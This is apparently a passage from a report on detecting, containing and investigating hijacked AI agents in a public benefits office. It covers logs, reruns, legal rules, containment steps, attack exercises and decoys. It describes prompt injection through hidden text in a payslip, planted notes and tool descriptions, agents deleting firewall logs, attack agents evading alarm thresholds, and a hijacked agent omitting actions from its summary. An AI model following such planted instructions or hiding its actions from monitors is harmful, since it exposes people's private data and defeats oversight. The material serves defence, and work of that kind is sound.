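Designers can make some actions reversible by adding a delay or keeping old versions. Staff can withdraw a letter at noon if it is held for the afternoon mail, and a case system that saves every version of a note can restore the correct one. Disclosure can't be undone once a former partner has learned an address. The office should therefore put its strictest limits on what the agent can send outside the office, and can rely more on review and correction for changes to its own records.

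## Detecting, stopping and investigating agent incidents

Even the redesigned benefits system gives an attacker some opportunities, and an agent that plans its own work gives many more. Somebody therefore has to notice a hijacking, stop it and work out what the agent did. This is harder than with an ordinary intruder, because a hijacked agent looks much like one doing its job.

### Why a hijacked agent is hard to spot

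Security software mostly finds intruders by matching activity against known signs of attack, such as a malicious file, or by flagging accounts that depart from their usual behavior. In the payslip attack, the software has nothing to match, because the agent uses its own account and usual tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice, warns that intruders now hijack service accounts and other non-human identities, which blend into normal business operations.

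Usual behavior is also hard to define for an agent. The benefits agent may open two records for one application and nine for a more complicated household, and its behavior can change overnight if the supplier updates the model. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect attack agents to vary their methods, stay below alarm thresholds and hide among the agents that IT departments run. This is a forecast, and the Artex intrusions of autumn 2026 were noisy. But a hijacked agency agent can be quiet because it doesn't have to search for a way in.

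The logs are little help to someone who doesn't already know what to look for. If the benefits agent makes ten tool calls per application, the office logs 1,500 calls a day, nearly all of them lookups and form letters. A theft involving forty lookups would make up less than 3 percent of that day's log, and each entry would look like the ones around it.

### Useful signals and the cost of false alarms

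According to the FBI's notice, attackers' agents tend to make fast decisions, quickly modify failed requests, and use credentials they have just discovered. Speed and retries don't help in monitoring the benefits agent, because any agent works that way. Using a newly discovered credential would be alarming, because the agent should only use tokens that the office's software obtains for it. In its November alert, CISA advises organizations to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that a system doesn't normally send. CISA had intruders in mind, but an agency can monitor its own agents for the same things.

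Signals tied to the agent's task are even better. A refused request for record 2210, or a letter containing an address the task didn't need, points to one run and one payslip.

Monitoring refused requests can produce far fewer false alarms than looking for unusual behavior. In this invented example, the benefits agent handles 37,500 applications a year, attackers hijack ten of those runs, and a detector of unusual behavior flags 90 percent of hijacked runs and 1 percent of ordinary ones. The detector catches nine hijackings and raises about 375 false alarms, so one alarm in 43 is real. At 70 minutes per alarm, the investigations take about 450 hours a year. If refused requests also reveal nine of the ten hijackings but occur in just one ordinary run in 10,000, the office gets about four false alarms a year, and most of its alarms are real. Refusals would still miss an attack that requires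 nothing outside the agent's task, like the former partner's attempt to get an applicant's address into a letter.

Security teams already have more alerts than they can handle. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite one study in which security centers received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 percent unreviewed, and another in which as many as 99 percent of alerts were false in some places. AI can help sort alerts. In a controlled test, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45 to 61 percent faster, and in a research exercise a partly autonomous assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Few independent evaluations come from real operations.

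Hidden text in the payslip could also mislead a model that reviews the benefits agent's logs. The office should restrict that model as tightly as the one that reads payslips in the redesigned system, and it shouldn't close a case based only on that model's all-clear.

### The evidence an investigation needs

To find out why an agent opened forty strangers' records, investigators have to reconstruct what was in its context window at each step. An ordinary access log holds only a small part of that.

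| Evidence | What it can establish | How an office loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in force at the time | Whether the office itself told the agent to do this | Someone edits the instructions and keeps no earlier version |
| Text the agent had read, including documents, tool descriptions and saved notes | Where a planted instruction came from | The software discards the context window when the run ends |
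| Exact model version and settings | Whether the behavior began with an update, and which model to test | The log gives only a product name |
| Every tool call and its result | What the agent opened, changed and sent | The case system logs lookups, but nobody keeps copies of the letters |
| Permissions used | Whether an access check failed or worked as designed | The token expires and the server keeps no record of what it allowed |
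| Chain of delegation | Who assigned the task and which sub-agents took part | All the sub-agents share one account |

An agent's closing summary is weak evidence because a hijacked agent may leave things out. Asking the model afterward why it opened certain records is no better, because it will generate a new explanation that may be plausible but wrong.

CISA advises organizations to send their logs to a separate platform that defenders protect from tampering. This would defeat an attack described in the five-country guidance, in which an insider gets a patching agent to delete the firewall logs. CISA also wants teams to practice saving disk images, files and the contents of a computer's memory quickly. While an agent is running, memory may hold the only copy of its context window.

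Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organizations that run essential services, recommends keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days. A false note that an attacker plants in a benefits case might not matter until next year's renewal, long after a 90-day log has been deleted. But full logs contain copies of every medical letter and bank statement the agent has read, so thieves would want them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that keeping detailed identity records for investigations can conflict with privacy laws that require organizations to hold as little personal data as possible. The office could encrypt the full text, let very few people open it, and keep the bare list of tool calls for longer.

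### Running the agent again

Running the agent on application 4471 a second time often won't reproduce its request for record 2210. The software usually picks each token partly at random from the model's more likely choices. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how a busy server groups its calculations can change a token, and one changed token can lead to a different action. The supplier may also have updated the model, or a malicious tool server may have gone back to sending harmless text.

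If the hidden text in the payslip works in 5 percent of runs, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that twenty reruns will all come out clean, so clean reruns don't prove that the payslip is harmless.

Investigators who have the saved context window can test whether the hidden lines caused the agent to request the stranger's record. On a copy of the system, they can run the model 200 times on the exact text and 200 times with the hidden lines removed. If the model requests the record ten times with the lines and never without them, the lines very probably caused the original request. The test requires the same model version, and suppliers retire old ones, so the office's contract should require the supplier to keep retired versions available for investigations. The test only shows how the model tends to respond to the text, so the office also needs the original log of tool calls to establish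 what the agent did on the day.

### Who can demand an explanation

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, a US agency must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. The agency's inspector general evaluates its security every year and can demand its records. If the agency didn't log what an AI agent opened and sent, it can't say how many people an incident affected, although neither rule requires it to reproduce what the agent did.

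The Freedom of Information Act covers only existing records, so a requester can't obtain what an agent read if the agency never saved it. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but not every prompt or output counts as a record.

When someone challenges the loss of a benefit in court, judges generally review the decision on the reasons and records the agency had at the time, and rerunning the agent produces neither. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to show that a log is what they say it is. The Federal Rules of Evidence let them do this by showing that the system behind the log produces accurate results, which is far easier for ordinary logging software than for a model's account of its own actions. The agency also may not control the investigation, because under Presidential Policy Directive 41 the FBI leads the government's threat response to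 significant cyber incidents, including collecting evidence and identifying the attacker's other targets.

### Containment in order

An office that discovers the payslip theft in progress should work in this order:

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** This can take seconds and stops new lookups even if nobody knows where the agent is running. The FBI's guide warns that blocking new logins may not end a session that is already open. The office therefore has to end open sessions too, and cancel any tokens and keys the agent holds.
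2. **Stop the agent and any agents it started.** Revocation doesn't clear the context window, and a sub-agent may still hold a token. Staff also have to pause the scheduler, or a new run will start in the morning. If the software hasn't saved the context window, they should copy it before they end the run.
3. **Isolate what the agent touched.** The office holds the afternoon mail, locks the notes the agent saved so that no other agent loads them, and quarantines the payslip. It also checks every agent that received this one's output.
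4. **Undo the changes.** Staff restore earlier versions of notes and re-examine decisions that relied on the altered ones. This comes last because an agent that is still running could make the same changes again. If any letters have already gone out, the office has to warn the people whose details were in them.

The office should then search its stored applications for the same hidden text, since the attacker may have filed more than once.

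### Authority granted in advance

CISA's alert tells organizations to designate people who can carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and staff have tested. It also tells them to write and regularly practice plans for attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, exposed passwords or keys, and abuse of the permissions that programs use to call one another. These plans are all for intrusions by attackers' agents. The ten voluntary practices on rogue agents that NIST, CISA and the NSA listed in October are closer to what an agency needs for its own agents.

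The FBI's Countershift campaign began on November 30 and runs until March 1 in all 55 FBI field offices (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). County governments, police departments and companies can join. The campaign names six changes in how attackers work and one defensive action for each. The first action is to defend at machine speed, which mostly means deciding before an emergency who may act. The second is to secure machine identities, so that teams know what each key can reach and how to shut it off. The third is to check software updates before installing them. The other three concern impersonation, AI tools connected to sensitive systems, and outages that disable recovery systems (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*).

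The FBI's guide to the first action cites one security company's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. The guide advises organizations to pick one service that people depend on and write down which protections act automatically, what the responder on call may do without asking, and under what conditions the person in charge would take the service offline. They should also name a substitute for that person and ask their suppliers which protections block an attack and which only send an alert. For example, the benefits office might let the responder suspend the agent at 2 a.m. but not shut down the case system.

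### Automatic shutdown and public services

The FBI's December notice recommends that organizations automate core containment steps, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, and have staff review the activity afterward. The guide is more cautious and leaves any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person responsible for that service. An agency can follow both if its automatic steps are narrow enough that they could not interrupt an essential service.

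In the invented example, the detector for unusual behavior raises about one and a half false alarms each working day. Suspending the whole agent for a 70-minute investigation after every alarm would put it out of action for more than a fifth of an eight-hour day. If only the run that triggered the alarm were stopped, one or two applicants would wait a little longer for a letter.

Shutting down the case system could delay payments that people need for food and rent. An attacker could cause a shutdown by uploading documents designed to set off the alarm. The FBI advises organizations to start with narrow, reversible protections and to set a review time for each one, so that a suspension isn't forgotten and left in place all weekend. It considers a restricted mode safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems. The benefits office could similarly let the agent keep sorting applications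 while caseworkers check every letter.

Shutting down an agent also depends on having people who can do its work. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to check an application by hand, 150 applications take 37.5 hours, nearly a day's work for five people. An office that cut those jobs when it introduced the agent can't leave it switched off for long, even if its plan allows it.

### Attack exercises

The FBI's guide suggests small tests that an office can run in a week. In one, staff open a session with a practice account, disable the account, and check that the session ends and that everyone else can keep working. In another, a substitute has to make the usual approver's decision without being able to reach them. After testing a protection, staff repeat an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to confirm that the service still works.

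An exercise on the benefits agent should include a simulated attack. Testers would work on a copy with invented records and plant malicious instructions in a payslip, a saved note and a tool description. If an instruction fails, they should reword it and try again. The security team shouldn't know the date of the exercise. The office would then measure how long the team took to notice the attack, and check whether every sub-agent stopped and whether staff could restore the notes. Finally, an investigator who has only the logs should try to find the payslip that carried the instructions. If the investigator can't find it, the office learns what its logs are missing before a real incident.

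The FBI also recommends automated testing, because periodic tests by human specialists only measure how well an organization resists attackers who work at human speed.

Government bodies have run parts of such an exercise. CAISI's hijacking tests used simulated workplaces, not an agency's own system. In June 2024, CISA held a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through an AI security incident. In January 2025, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office reported that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested language models for use in military medicine, as a chatbot and as a tool for summarizing medical notes, and produced over 800 findings. Neither tool could take the kind of actions a hijacker wants.

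Audits offer only indirect evidence of how prepared agencies are for agent incidents. Inspectors general rate each agency's incident response every year, but the ratings cover its systems in general, so a good rating doesn't show that an office could stop one agent and everything it had started. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had not met White House requirements for logging events on their systems. Some have probably improved since, but saving an agent's full context window is more demanding than the logging they struggled with.

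### Decoys and shared warnings

Defenders have used decoys, known as honeypots, since at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll set out bait at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to track a West German hacker. A decoy might be a fake server, document or password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so it raises very few false alarms. Amazon runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors that imitate cloud systems.

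Decoys designed to identify AI agents also exist, but mainly as research. Palisade Research built a fake server that showed hidden instructions to anyone who connected. A language model might follow them, while a person or a simple program almost certainly would not. The researchers also timed the replies, because models answer faster than people. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts, of which 14 appeared to come from AI agents and three passed both tests, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Those numbers predate Artex, and most of the traffic was probably random scanning, so they are weak evidence of how common attack agents are now.

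The benefits office could also add decoy records for invented applicants to its case system. If one record in a hundred were a decoy, a hijacked agent that took 40 records at random would open at least one decoy about 33 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^40). A thief who wanted one particular person's record would not open a decoy. The office would have to keep the invented applicants out of its payments, its statistics and the agent's ordinary searches.

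Governments already share warnings about attackers' agents. The FBI's December notice lists about a hundred internet addresses linked to recent attacks. It advises organizations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and a listed one may now belong to someone harmless. The notice also describes traces Artex can leave, such as its name in web requests, which attackers can change.

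To protect itself from a malicious payslip, an agency that uses the same model as the benefits office would need to know the wording of the hidden text, the model version and the tools involved. A list of addresses wouldn't be enough. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a standard format for alerts about agents and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would pool information. They argue that attackers can divide an operation among several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough to recognize it. In one study they cite, splitting the task of writing malicious code between two models raised the success rate from 3 to 43 percent.

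Agencies may be slow to contribute, since a detailed report of a hijacking could help other attackers copy it. Some organizations are also uneasy about receiving warnings. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that an organization that has been warned of a threat may have to answer for how it responded.
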